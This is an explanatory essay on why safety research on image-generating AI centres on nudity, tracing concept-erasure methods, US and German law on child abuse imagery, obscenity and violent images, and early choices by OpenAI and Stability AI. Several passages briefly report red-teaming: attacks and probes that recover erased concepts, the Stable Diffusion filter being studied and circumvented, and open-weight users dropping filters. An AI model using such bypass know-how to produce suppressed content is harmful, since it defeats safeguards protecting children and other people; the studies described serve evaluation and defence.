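# How law and liability around sexual imagery shaped safety research on image-generating AI

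## What is concept suppression, and how much of it is about nudity?

Concept suppression is any technique that stops an image-generating AI model from producing a chosen kind of content, such as nudity, a particular painter's style, a cartoon character or a celebrity's face. Research papers mostly call it concept erasure. It became a field of its own in 2023, the year after the first widely used text-to-image models came out. It exists because developers train these models on enormous collections of captioned images from the web, which include pornography, gore, copyrighted drawings and photographs of private people, and the finished models can produce similar content.

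*Erasing Concepts, Steering Generations* (Xie, Liu and Zhang, 2025), a survey of the field, lists the usual worries: pornographic scenes, violent imagery, biased depictions of people, and copyrighted material. Other lists, going back to 2022, add hate, harassment and self-harm. But when researchers test a suppression method on harmful content, they nearly always use nudity. Criminal law may be part of the reason, since it treats some sexual images more harshly than almost any violent ones. The liability of the firms that build or host image generators may also contribute, as may the rules of the platforms and payment companies they depend on. Or nudity may just be easy to measure, since a publicly available detector for naked bodies existed before the field did.

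### From prompt to picture

Nearly all of this research concerns diffusion models, which generate images by starting from random noise and removing it step by step, guided by a text prompt. To train one, developers gradually add random noise to images until only static remains. They then give a neural network the images at various stages of this process and train it to estimate the noise. Once its estimates are good, developers can generate an image by starting from pure static and repeatedly subtracting some of the estimated noise. The experiments described below typically use thirty to fifty rounds of subtraction.

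Most of those experiments use Stable Diffusion, an open-weight model, so anyone can download its parameters, change them and run the model. The model works on a compressed version of the image rather than on the pixels, and a decoder then expands the result into a full picture.

A text encoder turns each word or word fragment in the prompt into a long list of numbers. The encoder is usually CLIP, a model built to match images with captions. Cross-attention layers inside the denoising network then compare every region of the half-formed image with every word and mix in information from the words that fit best. In "a dog on a red sofa", the word "dog" mostly shapes one patch of the picture and "red" another.

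A technique called guidance also strengthens the prompt's influence. At each step the network estimates the noise once with the prompt and once without it. *To Erase, or Not to Erase* (2026) gives the formula, which multiplies the difference between the two estimates by a factor and adds the result to the estimate without the prompt. Researchers commonly set the factor at 7.5, which exaggerates whatever the prompt contributed. A negative factor pushes the picture away from the prompt, and many suppression methods are essentially versions of this technique.

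An image model has no list of subjects from which an engineer could delete one. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that the field assumes concepts are at least partly separate inside the model. Removing one concept can damage others, which shows how partial that separation is. *Erasing Without Collateral Damage* (Upman, Jain and Gowda, 2026) compared several ways of removing Snoopy and measured how much pictures of other things changed. It used FID, a standard measure of the distance between two sets of images, where a lower number means they are more alike. With MACE, a well-known method from 2024, pictures of Mickey Mouse changed by 118 points and pictures of dogs by 43. With the paper's own method, which shields a small set of neighbouring concepts, the figures were about 4 and 2.

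### Four places to step in

Someone who wants to keep a kind of content out of an image model's output can act on the training data, the model's weights, the generation process or the finished image.

Training-data filtering uses a classifier to remove images of a concept before training starts. *ActErase* (Sun, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) mentions two common classifiers: NudeNet, which detects exposed and covered body parts, and Q16, which labels images as inappropriate without giving a reason. Filtering is the only approach meant to keep the model from learning the concept in the first place. It is also the most expensive, because it requires training from scratch, and a developer who discovers a new problem after release would have to start again. Sun and colleagues add that a filtered model may still produce the concept from prompts that look safe.

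Most methods therefore take a finished model and alter its weights, the numbers that store what it learned in training. The researcher picks a target concept to suppress and a harmless anchor concept to replace it, then adjusts the weights until a request for the target yields the anchor. For "Van Gogh" the anchor can be plain "painting", as in *Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection* (2026). Some methods adjust the weights by further training, while others calculate the change in one step, which is much faster. *Orthogonal Concept Erasure for Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that removing 100 celebrities on a single high-end processor took between 30 and 90 minutes with three established training methods and 4.3 seconds with its own calculation.

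An altered model may still have the ability it was meant to lose. In *VisualErase*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked Stable Diffusion for pictures in Van Gogh's style, and a classifier recognised the style in 76% of them. After treatment with Erased Stable Diffusion, a widely used method from 2023, the figure fell to 2%, but a probe that bypasses the text prompt still recovered the style in 60% of attempts. This suggests that the older methods mostly break the link between the words and the image, leaving the model still able to make the image. With the new method in *VisualErase*, the same probe recovered the style in 0% of attempts. *Erased but Recoverable* (2026) raises a related concern, that researchers have paid little attention to whether suppression survives further training, which is routine with open-weight models.

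Other methods leave the weights unchanged and intervene while the model generates the picture. They can steer each denoising step away from the target concept, subtract part of a word's signal to the cross-attention layers, or, as in *ActErase*, replace some of the network's internal activity with activity recorded under a harmless prompt. These methods are quick to set up, but *TEA* (2026) notes that they remain vulnerable to prompts written to defeat them and add computation to every picture. Most are called "training-free", but many authors also use that term for weight edits calculated without training, so a "training-free" method may or may not leave the model unchanged.

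The last measure is the output filter, a classifier that checks the finished image and blocks it if it looks forbidden. Xie and colleagues note that commercial services often rely on such filters, and that users can get around them. A company that runs a model on its own servers can combine all four kinds of measure. But anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without the output filters and generation-time steps, because these are software around the model. That is probably a large part of the appeal of changing the weights.

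Wherever the intervention happens, researchers judge it by how reliably it removes the target concept and how much else it removes. *Beyond Text Prompts* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the second criterion. It suppressed "gun" with six methods, then tested whether the models could still draw a camera, which has a roughly similar shape and is also pointed at people. The untouched model scored 92.5% on cameras. The score fell to 39.7% with one earlier method, which learns from example pictures as well as words, but was 92.1% with the paper's new method.

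### Three kinds of sexual imagery

"Nudity" in these papers nearly always means a visibly naked body, and that covers pictures with very different legal and moral standing.

Lawful adult nudity, the broadest category, includes life drawing, Renaissance painting, medical illustration and pornography involving consenting adults. For an image generator, it also includes pictures of adults who do not exist. Non-consensual intimate imagery means sexual or intimate images of an identifiable person made or shared without their consent. AI has added a new form, nudification, which turns an ordinary picture of a real person into an intimate one. Child sexual abuse material (CSAM) means sexually explicit depictions of a person under 18.

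The amount of bare skin in an image does not separate these categories. Whether an image is non-consensual depends on who is in it and whether that person agreed, and the image itself doesn't show consent. Whether it is CSAM depends on age. A detector of exposed body parts may well return the same labels for a museum nude and a fabricated nude of a colleague, although the fabricated one can ruin that person's life.

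The standard experiments also treat likeness and nudity separately. Xiang and colleagues, for instance, suppress a celebrity's likeness and suppress nudity as separate targets, each with its own test. The likeness test checks whether a face-recognition program still identifies the celebrity. The nudity test checks whether an image contains recognisable explicit nudity, regardless of who is shown. A good result on the nudity test is therefore evidence about naked bodies in general, but only indirect evidence about pictures of real people made without their consent, and even less direct evidence about CSAM.

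### What recent papers test

A search of the preprint server arXiv for "concept erasure in text-to-image diffusion models", a phrase that names no particular target, gives some idea of how concentrated the research is. Run with nine start dates between 1 December 2025 and 1 November 2026, the search returned 20 papers, the earliest from January 2026. The count below covers seven of them, six of which are discussed above. *Neighbor-Aware Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026), the seventh, focuses on removing one concept without harming closely related ones.

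| Paper | Nudity | Artistic style | Objects or characters | Celebrities | Violence or hate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | yes | three painters | yes | no | no |
| *Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection* | yes | set of 60 styles | set of 20 object types | no | no |
| *Neighbor-Aware Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* | yes | two artists | flowers, dog breeds | three | no |
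| Li and colleagues | yes | Van Gogh | gun, tench, church | portraits only | no |
| *Orthogonal Concept Erasure for Diffusion Models* | yes | three painters | ten everyday classes | up to 100 | no |
| Upman and colleagues | no | three painters | three cartoon characters | three | no |
| Xiang and colleagues | yes | Van Gogh | no | one | no |

All seven test artistic style. Six test nudity, and six test objects or characters. Four test named celebrities, and a fifth tests portraits. None scores violence, hate, harassment or self-harm.

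The sample is small, at seven papers, and it wasn't random. The search engine ranked the results, and the phrase "concept erasure" favours work descended from a handful of methods published in 2023 and 2024. The search would be more likely to miss work described as safety guidance or content moderation, which may well test a wider range of harms. Even if seven randomly chosen papers included no test for violence, up to about a third of all such papers could still have one. The count can therefore support a claim about what is usual, but not a percentage for the field.

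On those terms, the research is not all about nudity, and style is a more common target. Papers target painters' styles and cartoon characters because of copyright, and celebrities because of people's control over their likeness. Dog breeds, churches and the tench (a freshwater fish) are harmless subjects used to show that a method works. Nudity is the only target that the papers try to suppress as harmful content.

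The gun comes closest to being an exception, though not very close. Li and colleagues list it with the fish and the church as one of several "diverse visual entities" and measure whether a gun appears in the picture. This is a poor measure of violence because many violent images contain no gun, and some images of guns, such as one in a display case, aren't violent.

Five of the six papers that test nudity draw on Inappropriate Image Prompts (I2P), a set of 4,703 prompts from real users that spans seven categories of harm. The neighbour-aware paper describes the set as covering violence, self-harm and sexual content, then runs NudeNet on the resulting pictures and reports how much nudity is left. *Orthogonal Concept Erasure for Diffusion Models* similarly introduces the prompts as violent and sexual, but scores the sexual content. The models presumably produced some violent images too, but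 the published scores don't measure violence.

Much of the adversarial testing, in which researchers check whether a determined user could bring suppressed content back, also focuses on nudity. Sun and colleagues report their main robustness results on seven sets of prompts, all scored for nudity, and *Orthogonal Concept Erasure for Diffusion Models* runs both of its attack benchmarks on sexual content. But *VisualErase* runs the same seven attacks on styles, celebrities and nudity, and *Beyond Text Prompts* also tests its suppression of guns against attacks.

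Papers outside the count use similar tests. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) test *AEGIS*, a method designed to withstand such attacks, on nudity, Van Gogh's style and churches. They call these "three representative categories" and say they chose them by following previous work. Sun and colleagues call nudity, artistic style and objects "three critical erasure tasks". Following precedent is reasonable, because a new method needs to be comparable with the old ones, but it also means that a choice of test can persist for years without anyone having to defend it again.

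Two more of the 20 search results also lean toward nudity. *To Erase, or Not to Erase* defines the field's goal as preventing images of undesired concepts and gives one example, nudity. The summary of *GRACE* (Gong, Liang and colleagues, 2026) most prominently features a 17.86% improvement in the "NSFW reduction rate". NSFW ("not safe for work") can include gore and hate symbols, but in this literature it often means little besides nudity.

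The survey by Xie and colleagues, which covers methods published up to May 2025, suggests that the habit is older than the 2026 papers. Violence is prominent in its explanation of why suppression matters, and its definition of NSFW content lists nudity, graphic violence and hate symbols together. But its examples of what the methods can remove are artistic styles, physical objects, celebrity identity and "sensitive content like nudity". Its opening illustration shows a model before and after the removal of Van Gogh's style, a car and an actress. The survey also sorts methods by whether they suppress a single explicit concept or several concepts at once, but this classification doesn't show which methods worked against violent images.

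One of the 20 papers does address violence directly. *Prototype-Guided Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2026) distinguishes narrow concepts, such as Pikachu or a well-known businessman, from broad ones, such as "sexual" and "violent". It argues that existing methods handle narrow concepts well but do worse on broad ones, because a broad concept takes many different forms. Its method collects typical examples of a broad concept from the model's internal representations and steers away from all of them. The paper reports that this removes broad concepts substantially more reliably.

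The inclusion of "sexual" among the difficult concepts is surprising, given how good the nudity scores look elsewhere. In *ActErase*, NudeNet's count of exposed body parts across the I2P prompts falls from 665 to 6. Both results can be right if they measure different things, since an image can be sexual even when everyone in it is dressed, and a body-part detector would miss it. If so, the field has become very good at removing visible nudity, the most concrete part of a broad concept, but nudity scores are weak evidence of how well it removes other sexual content, let alone violent content.

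## Why does the law treat sexual images differently from violent or hateful ones?

In the United States, possessing a sexually explicit picture of a child can be a serious federal crime, whatever the picture is for and even if no one else ever sees it. By contrast, Americans may generally make, keep and publish pictures of a massacre or posters celebrating a racist movement, with or without an image generator. If criminal law led researchers to focus on nudity, it probably did so through this difference.

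The difference begins with the First Amendment, which protects pictures as well as words. The Supreme Court lets governments ban speech because of its content only in a few narrow categories, such as true threats, incitement, defamation, obscenity and CSAM. Two of these, obscenity and CSAM, are about sex, but no category covers violence or hatred as such.

### Obscenity and child abuse are separate grounds

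Courts judge obscenity by a three-part test from *Miller v. California* (1973). The average person, applying community standards, must find that the work as a whole appeals to a "prurient" (roughly, unhealthy) interest in sex. The work must show sexual conduct defined by state law in a patently offensive way. It must also lack serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value. A year later, in *Jenkins v. Georgia*, the Supreme Court added that nudity alone is not enough. Life drawing and much pornography are lawful under these rules.

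In *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), the Supreme Court held that a state may regulate obscenity but may not punish someone merely for having obscene material at home. The case concerned three reels of film that police found in a man's house.

The Supreme Court made CSAM its own category of unprotected speech in *New York v. Ferber* (1982), after a man sold two films of boys to an undercover police officer. A recent appeals ruling, Law.co's *United States v. Steven Anderegg* (2026), sets out the Court's reasons. States have an overriding interest in protecting children. The images are a permanent record of the abuse, and their circulation adds to the harm. Selling them encourages people to produce more, and their value is slight at best. The Court also thought the new category was consistent with its earlier decisions.

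This reasoning does not depend on community standards or artistic merit. *Addressing Computer-Generated Child Sex Abuse Imagery* (Pfefferkorn, 2024) gives the example of a journalist's photograph of a soldier abusing a child in a war zone, which could be CSAM without being obscene. In *Osborne v. Ohio* (1990), the Court later allowed states to punish possession of CSAM at home. The justices reasoned that Ohio was trying to destroy a market that exploited children, not to control what Osborne thought.

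Under section 2252A of the U.S. Code, receiving or distributing CSAM carries 5 to 20 years in prison. Possession carries up to 10 years, or up to 20 if the child is prepubescent or under 12. Someone who had fewer than three images has a defence if they promptly destroyed them or reported them to the police, and showed them to nobody else. The section has no exception for research, which constrains anyone who wants to test an image model for this content.

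### When no child exists

*Ferber* and *Osborne* both rest on harm to real children. In 1996 Congress went further and banned any image that "appears to be" of a minor engaging in sexually explicit conduct, including images made entirely by computer. An adult-entertainment trade association challenged the ban, and the Supreme Court struck it down in *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002). The majority reasoned that making a virtual image involves no crime and no victim.

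The government had offered four other justifications, and the Court rejected them all. The government argued that offenders might use virtual images to seduce children, but the Court said it can't ban material for adults just because a child might see it. The government also argued that the images might encourage abuse, but the Court held that a tendency to encourage crime doesn't justify a ban without a much more direct connection between the speech and the crime. The third argument was that virtual images sustained the market for real ones. The Court found this implausible, because if buyers treated the two as interchangeable, few producers would risk prison by abusing a child. Finally, the government argued that prosecutors might struggle to prove that a picture showed a real child. The Court answered that a government may not suppress lawful speech in order to suppress unlawful speech.

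That last answer looks less secure than it did in 2002. Justice Thomas agreed with the result but warned that technology might one day make real abuse images impossible to prosecute, in which case a ban on some virtual ones could be justified. Pfefferkorn doubts that this has happened. Defendants have long claimed that their pictures were computer-generated, but juries have rarely believed them because they offered speculation rather than evidence about the pictures in question. Pfefferkorn also argues that, in principle, the government shouldn't respond to an acquittal for lack of proof by outlawing something else. That objection still holds, but most of the failed defences date from years when few people could have made a convincing fake.

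Congress responded to the Court with the PROTECT Act of 2003. The Act replaced "appears to be" with "indistinguishable from" and created a separate offence, section 1466A, based on obscenity. Pfefferkorn describes the obscenity offence as a backup that would survive even if the Court struck down the new wording.

### Which AI-generated images are illegal

Whether an AI-generated image is illegal depends on who is in it, how realistic it is, what data the model was trained on and whether the image is obscene. Section 2252A of the U.S. Code relies on the definition of child pornography in section 2256, *Definitions for chapter*.

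The clearest case is an image altered or generated to show an identifiable child in a sexual situation, which the federal definition of child pornography expressly covers even if nobody abused that child to make it. Most appeals courts that have considered such images hold that the First Amendment does not protect them, because they damage the child's reputation, privacy and emotional health. The Eighth Circuit gives them some protection but still upheld a conviction for distributing one.

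Possessing these altered images seems to be a crime under section 2252A. The section's possession offence covers "child pornography" generally, and the definition of that term includes altered images of identifiable minors. The Fifth Circuit upheld a possession conviction for such images in *United States v. Mecham* (2020). Pfefferkorn, however, writes that the section does not punish simple possession of them.

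A photorealistic picture of a child who does not exist falls under the "indistinguishable" clause, which applies when an ordinary viewer would conclude that the child is real. The clause excludes drawings, cartoons, sculptures and paintings. As written, it covers much of what a modern image generator could produce. But its wording is hard to distinguish from the wording that the Court struck down, and when Pfefferkorn wrote in February 2024, no court had ruled on whether it was constitutional. Pfefferkorn expects courts to protect these images if they are not obscene, show no identifiable child and come from a model that was not trained on real abuse images.

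The definition also covers images whose production "involves the use of a minor", and Pfefferkorn argues that this includes output from a model trained on photographs of abuse, because the training made new use of them. The argument is strong for a model deliberately trained on such photographs, but harder to apply to a general-purpose model whose developers unknowingly included a few hundred among billions of ordinary pictures. If those few hundred were enough, almost any sexual image of an invented child from that model would count as the product of real abuse, and the 2002 decision would protect very little.

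Section 1466A of the U.S. Code, *Obscene visual representations of the sexual abuse of children*, avoids most of these questions. It covers obscene depictions of minors of any kind, including cartoons, even if the minor does not exist. Producing, receiving or distributing such an image carries the same sentence as distributing CSAM, 5 to 20 years. Prosecutors seldom used the section before image generators arrived. Pfefferkorn counted 138 court decisions citing it by December 2023, against 7,475 citing section 2252A, and suggests that obscenity may be harder to prove. In 2022, for instance, the Fifth Circuit reversed a conviction over a simple drawing of an adolescent girl because it did not find the drawing patently offensive. The section also has a broader version that drops most of the *Miller* test and requires only that certain graphic images lack serious value. That version is more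 open to challenge, and prosecutors almost never use it.

None of these provisions uses nudity as its test. A picture of a naked child is not CSAM unless it shows sexually explicit conduct, which includes a "lascivious" display of the genitals. In 1994 Congress declared that such a display can occur even when the child is clothed. The classifier that most suppression papers use detects bare skin, which is different from what the statutes prohibit.

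### The case of Steven Anderegg

*United States v. Anderegg* tested section 1466A on images from Stable Diffusion, the model that most suppression research uses. Judge Lee (2026) recounts in *United States of America v. Steven Anderegg* that the case began in October 2023, when Meta reported that an Instagram user had sent apparently AI-generated abuse images to a minor. Prosecutors allege that Anderegg, a software engineer, made hundreds of realistic images on his laptop. They charged him with producing, distributing and possessing obscene images of minors, and with transferring them to a child under 16. They concede that the images show no real child.

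A trial judge relied on *Stanley* to dismiss the possession charge, and the government appealed. In August 2026 the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin, upheld the dismissal. The other three charges were not part of the appeal and remain in place.

The government argued that *Stanley* did not apply because Anderegg's computer and software had crossed state lines and because *Stanley* concerned obscenity involving adults. The judges replied that Stanley's films had almost certainly crossed state lines too, and that the 1969 decision was based on the privacy of the home, regardless of what the films showed. The government also argued that virtual images help offenders groom children, make abuse seem normal, sustain the market for real images and obstruct prosecutions. The judges thought the Supreme Court had rejected these arguments in 2002.

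The 2002 decision left room for better evidence of a link between virtual images and abuse. But according to the later opinion, as published on Law.co, the government offered none, and the judges' own reading of the research was inconclusive. They cited a 2021 report by the US Sentencing Commission, which found that 43.9% of people sentenced for possession had engaged in other aggravating conduct before or during the offence. They also cited the Commission's 2012 report, which said most research did not show that viewing such images causes people without other risk factors to commit sex offences. Both findings can be true, since people who already abuse children may also be more likely to collect images.

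Two of the three judges added that they would welcome guidance from the Supreme Court. They noted that AI images now burden investigators and that researchers had found hundreds of abuse images in a major training set. If developers want such images as training data, AI could increase demand for real abuse, which would raise again the concern behind *Osborne*. Neither side had developed that argument.

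The ruling protects keeping obscene virtual images at home, but not making, sending, or receiving them, so a person could lawfully keep a picture that was illegal to produce. In *United States v. Eddie Seaton* (CounselStack, 2025), the Eighth Circuit upheld the use of section 1466A against a man who had received obscene anime images, because the First Amendment does not protect obscenity, whether the children depicted are real or fictional.

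The Seventh Circuit's decision appeared to stand in early December 2026, with no sign of a rehearing or a petition to the Supreme Court. The usual 90-day deadline for a petition had passed on 23 November, although extensions are common. Calvert (2026), in *Modifying an Obscenity Law Exception Is a Must*, argues that the case shows why the Supreme Court needs to clarify the law.

### Violent and hateful images

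The Supreme Court has refused to make depictions of violence a separate category of unprotected speech. *United States v. Stevens* (2010) concerned a federal law against creating, selling or possessing depictions of animal cruelty for profit, which prosecutors had used against a man who sold videos of dogfights. The government proposed that courts weigh the value of a kind of speech against its harm to society. The Court called that proposal "startling and dangerous" and struck the law down by eight votes to one. It explained that *Ferber* was a special case because the market for the images was closely tied to the abuse of children.

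Justice Alito, the lone dissenter, argued that the same was true of "crush videos", in which people torture small animals on camera for viewers who find it arousing. The videos record a real crime that is committed in order to make them. Congress soon passed a narrower law that covered only obscene crush videos, so even this restriction on violent images relied on a sexual category.

A year later, in *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association*, the Court struck down a California law against selling violent video games to minors. California had modelled the law on obscenity rules, but Justice Scalia wrote for the majority that obscenity covers only sexual conduct. He pointed out that children's stories have always been full of gore. The majority also found that the state's research showed at most a correlation between violent games and aggression. In 2002, the justices had similarly wanted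 stronger evidence about virtual child abuse images.

In dissent, Justice Breyer asked why a state could stop a shop from selling a 13-year-old a magazine with a picture of a naked woman, but not a game in which the player ties up, tortures and kills a woman. The majority's answer was essentially that Americans have long restricted children's access to sexual material but not to violent stories. That history explains how the difference arose, but doesn't show that the picture is more harmful than the game.

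Hateful images have similar protection. *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969) involved film of a Ku Klux Klan rally with hooded men, guns and a burning cross. The Court overturned the speaker's conviction and held that a state may punish advocacy of violence only if it is intended to provoke imminent lawless action and likely to succeed. A still picture would seldom meet that standard. In *R.A.V. v. City of St. Paul* (1992), the city had prosecuted a teenager for helping to burn a cross on a Black family's lawn, using an ordinance against symbols that arouse anger on grounds such as race or religion. The Court struck down the ordinance because it singled out particular messages. The city could still have used laws against arson or threats, and in 2003 the Court allowed states to ban cross burning meant to intimidate.

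A violent or hateful image can be part of a crime, but usually because of what someone does with it. A user could put an AI-generated swastika in a history lesson or a death threat, and the picture could be the same in both. CSAM of a real child is itself illegal, and the abuse it records is a concrete justification for that rule. The justification is weaker when the child is invented, because the image then has no direct victim, just like an AI picture of a fictional murder. The law treats those two images differently largely because of an older tradition of punishing obscenity.

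### Platforms and Section 230

Federal law also requires online services to report any apparent child sexual abuse material (CSAM) they discover to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, a non-profit clearinghouse. It imposes no similar duty for a picture of a beheading. Services made more than 31 million reports in 2022, according to Pfefferkorn. The duty doesn't cover images that violate only section 1466A, but a moderator can't easily tell a realistic fake from a photograph. A service risks criminal liability and large fines if it fails to report real CSAM, but has broad immunity if it reports a lawful image by mistake, so it has a strong reason to report anything doubtful. Pfefferkorn notes that services already report cartoons.

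Section 230, added to the Communications Act in 1996, leaves this pressure in place. It prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of content that someone else provided, which blocks many lawsuits over users' posts. But it expressly leaves federal criminal law in force, including the chapters on obscenity and the sexual exploitation of children. To convict a company over CSAM, prosecutors must still prove that it acted knowingly. Courts have mostly read the exception as covering only prosecutions, so it doesn't usually help a victim who sues a platform over a user's post.

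It is unclear whether Section 230 covers content that an AI model generates. The section protects companies only for information that someone else provides, and it counts anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating content as a provider of it. A company could argue that its model is a neutral tool and that the user who wrote the prompt is the author, but the model produces the picture from only a few of the user's words. At a hearing in 2023, Justice Gorsuch suggested that AI-generated content may go beyond what the section protects. That seems the better reading for images, especially when the picture contains details the user never requested. If courts adopt it, companies that run image generators will face lawsuits that companies hosting the same pictures can avoid. More recent laws aimed at image generator companies add to their legal risk.

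### Germany draws the lines differently

Germany's constitution protects free expression but allows general laws to limit it, and its criminal code punishes several kinds of image that US law protects. Section 86a prohibits the public use or distribution of symbols of banned organisations, including the swastika, with exceptions for purposes such as art, teaching, research and news reporting. Section 130 prohibits Holocaust denial and inciting hatred against national, racial, religious or ethnic groups. Section 131 covers depictions that glorify or trivialise cruel violence against people or human-like beings.

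A company subject to German law thus has a legal reason to care whether its image generator produces Nazi symbols. But Germany also treats CSAM more severely than these other images. Its criminal code punishes possession of abuse images of children under 14, whether real or realistic, which would include many AI-generated pictures. The sections on hate symbols, incitement and glorified violence cover spreading the material, displaying it publicly, or making or stocking it for those purposes, but not keeping it privately. So the two countries differ on hateful and violent images in public, but of these kinds of images, both punish mere possession only for sexual images of children.

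The table summarises these rules. Unless a row names Germany, it describes US federal law.

| Kind of image | Making | Possessing | Sharing | Who is liable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSAM of a real child | crime | crime | crime | maker, holder, sharer; also a service that knowingly distributes it or fails to report it |
| AI image of an identifiable child in a sexual situation | crime if meant for sharing | probably a crime | crime | same as above |
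| Obscene image of an invented child | crime | crime, but not at home in the Seventh Circuit | crime | maker, holder, sharer |
| Realistic, non-obscene image of an invented child | disputed | disputed | disputed | probably nobody, under the 2002 decision |
| Intimate image of a real adult without consent | generally no | no | crime since 2025 | person who publishes it |
| Nudity or pornography with consenting or invented adults | no, unless obscene and meant for sale or distribution | no | only if obscene | distributor of obscene material |
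| Violent image | generally no | no | generally no | maker or distributor of obscene animal-crush videos |
| Hateful image | no | no | only as part of a threat, incitement or another crime | person who makes the threat or incites |
| Germany: banned symbols, incitement, glorified violence | crime if meant for spreading | no | crime, with exceptions | person who spreads or displays it |

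## Why did the makers of the first image models single out sexual content?

Only some of the makers of the first widely used image generators singled out sexual content. OpenAI removed both violent and sexual pictures from the training data for DALL·E 2, which it introduced in 2022, and said it wanted to keep the model from breaking its content policy. The developers of Stable Diffusion, which came out that August, concentrated on sexual content. Emad Mostaque, the founder of Stability AI, which funded and distributed Stable Diffusion, said he worried that people would use an open-weight model to make sexual images of children.

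### DALL·E 2 and DALL·E 3

OpenAI trained DALL·E 2 on hundreds of millions of captioned images from the internet. In its account of preparing them, OpenAI explains that a model trained on the unfiltered images would produce graphic or explicit pictures on request, and might produce them even for users who had asked for something innocent. These concerns apply to violence as much as to sex, and OpenAI filtered out both kinds of image.

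For each category, OpenAI staff wrote a definition and collected a few hundred examples that fitted it and a few hundred that did not. They trained a classifier on these and improved it by having people label difficult images. They set the classifier to catch nearly everything forbidden, even though it would also discard many harmless pictures. OpenAI reasoned that it could always teach a model something new later, but that making a model forget would be much harder. The filters removed about 5% of the dataset, and most of those images did not break OpenAI's rules.

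To measure the filters' effects, OpenAI trained two copies of GLIDE, an earlier image model, one on the filtered data and one on the original data. The filtered copy produced less explicit and graphic content, but also fewer images of women. For the prompt "a ceo", the unfiltered copy made more pictures of men than of women, and the filtered copy made pictures almost only of men. Filtering had also cut the frequency of the word "woman" in the dataset's captions by 14%, but "man" by only 6%.

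OpenAI suggested two possible causes. The original dataset may show women in sexualised contexts more often than men, so even an accurate filter for sexual content would remove more images of women. The classifiers may also have been biased. The 14% figure combines the effects of both filters, but the first explanation applies only to the filter for sexual content.

OpenAI compensated by giving the remaining images different weights in training. Suppose a dataset is half dogs and half cats, and a filter removes three quarters of the dogs and half of the cats. Counting each remaining dog twice restores the balance. OpenAI automated this with another classifier, which estimated whether an image came from the filtered or the unfiltered data. If the estimated chance of "unfiltered" was 80%, images of that kind were four times as common before filtering (0.8 divided by 0.2), so the image got a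 weight of four. With these weights, the change in the frequency of each word shrank to about 1%.

According to OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023), the company loosened its broad filters on sexual and violent training images and added narrower ones for the content it considered most important to exclude, such as graphic sexualisation and hateful imagery. This kept more training data and reduced the bias against images of women, who were over-represented among the sexual images that the filters caught.

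OpenAI also put more work into checking finished images. Early versions of DALL·E 3 sometimes produced suggestive pictures, especially of women, from innocent prompts such as a person enjoying a picnic. The company trained a classifier to detect "racy" images, meaning those that could contain nudity or sexual content. Pictures with only a small offensive area were especially hard to detect. On a set of 64 hard cases, the first version of the classifier detected one and the final version detected 50. When the classifier flagged a picture, the system could generate it again while steering away from whatever had triggered the flag. On prompts chosen to provoke unintended racy images, the released version of DALL·E 3 produced them 0.7% of the time.

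The system card lists four areas for OpenAI's internal evaluations: demographic bias, racy imagery, unintended racy imagery and pictures of public figures. Violence is not among them, although OpenAI had filtered it from the training data and its testers looked at other risks such as weapons and misinformation. So OpenAI, which had treated sex and violence alike in 2022, was measuring sexual content more closely a year later. It seems more likely that OpenAI was measuring a fault it had already seen in its own model than that it was responding to criminal law, since suggestive pictures of invented women are lawful.

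### Stable Diffusion's first output filter

The documentation for Stable Diffusion, quoted by Boykis (2022) in *Some notes on the Stable Diffusion safety filter*, listed many kinds of misuse, including demeaning portrayals of people and cultures, "egregious violence and gore", and sexual content shown to people who have not agreed to see it. But Rando, Paleka and colleagues (2022), in *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter*, found that the software's output filter checked only for sexual content. It compared each finished image with 17 sexual concepts and applied a stricter threshold when the image seemed to show a child.

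The extra strictness about children matches the law's priorities, but the filter was too crude to follow any legal distinction. Stöckl (2022), in *Evaluating a Synthetic Image Dataset Generated with Stable Diffusion*, took 26,204 nouns from WordNet, a database of word meanings, and generated ten pictures from the definition of each. The filter blocked 4,620 of the 262,040 pictures, or 1.76%, including some for "system clock". It also blocked a picture of dolphins that Boykis had tried to make.

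### Why Stable Diffusion 2.0 left out adult content

Anyone who runs an open-weight model can leave out its output filter, so Stability AI changed the training data for the next version, Stable Diffusion 2.0, released on 24 November 2022. According to the company's *Stable Diffusion 2.0 Release*, the model was trained on part of LAION-5B, a public dataset of more than five billion links to captioned web images. The company first removed adult content with a classifier made by LAION, the non-profit that compiled the dataset.

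Mostaque explained to users in a chat that you "can't have kids & nsfw in an open model", according to *Stable Diffusion made copying artists and generating porn harder* (2022), a report by The Verge. He said the choice was to "get rid of the kids or get rid of the nsfw".

Image models can combine things they have never seen together, such as an astronaut and a horse. A model that has learned what children look like and what adult sex looks like can combine those as well, even if its training data contained no abuse images. Once people have an open-weight model on their own computers, its developer can't refuse prompts or close accounts, so the developer has to act before release.

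The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion v2 removes NSFW images and causes protests* reports that Mostaque also thought it was hard to remove something from a trained model and much easier to add it. OpenAI had said the same about DALL·E 2. The concept suppression methods that appeared from 2023 onwards attempt the kind of removal that both companies considered hard. By Mostaque's reasoning, removing images of children would have worked equally well if a filter could find them all, but Stability AI chose to remove the adult content.

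The same argument could apply to violence, since a model that has learned about children and gore can combine those too. But Stability AI did not filter for gore. In its documentation for version 2.1, the company acknowledges that LAION-5B contains "adult, violent and sexual content" and describes LAION's NSFW detector as a partial remedy. It used that detector to remove adult content, so most of the violent images presumably stayed in.

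When users complained, Mostaque replied that the company had removed adult content mainly to make it less likely that people would use the model to portray children, according to an article from Mercury. This is probably the best evidence from the period that the special status of sexual images of children shaped a developer's decision, but it's only indirect evidence of the law's influence. The Decoder described the release as an attempt to be more legally compliant, though Mostaque's own explanation was about children rather than the law. Someone with no fear of prosecution could have made the same choice for the same reason.

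Many users were angry about the change. One complained that Stability AI had "nerfed", or weakened, the model, and another called the change censorship and said it went against the spirit of open source. Creative Bloq quotes a user who said the filter reacted to "every other classical painting". A group called Unstable Diffusion planned to raise money for models without restrictions.

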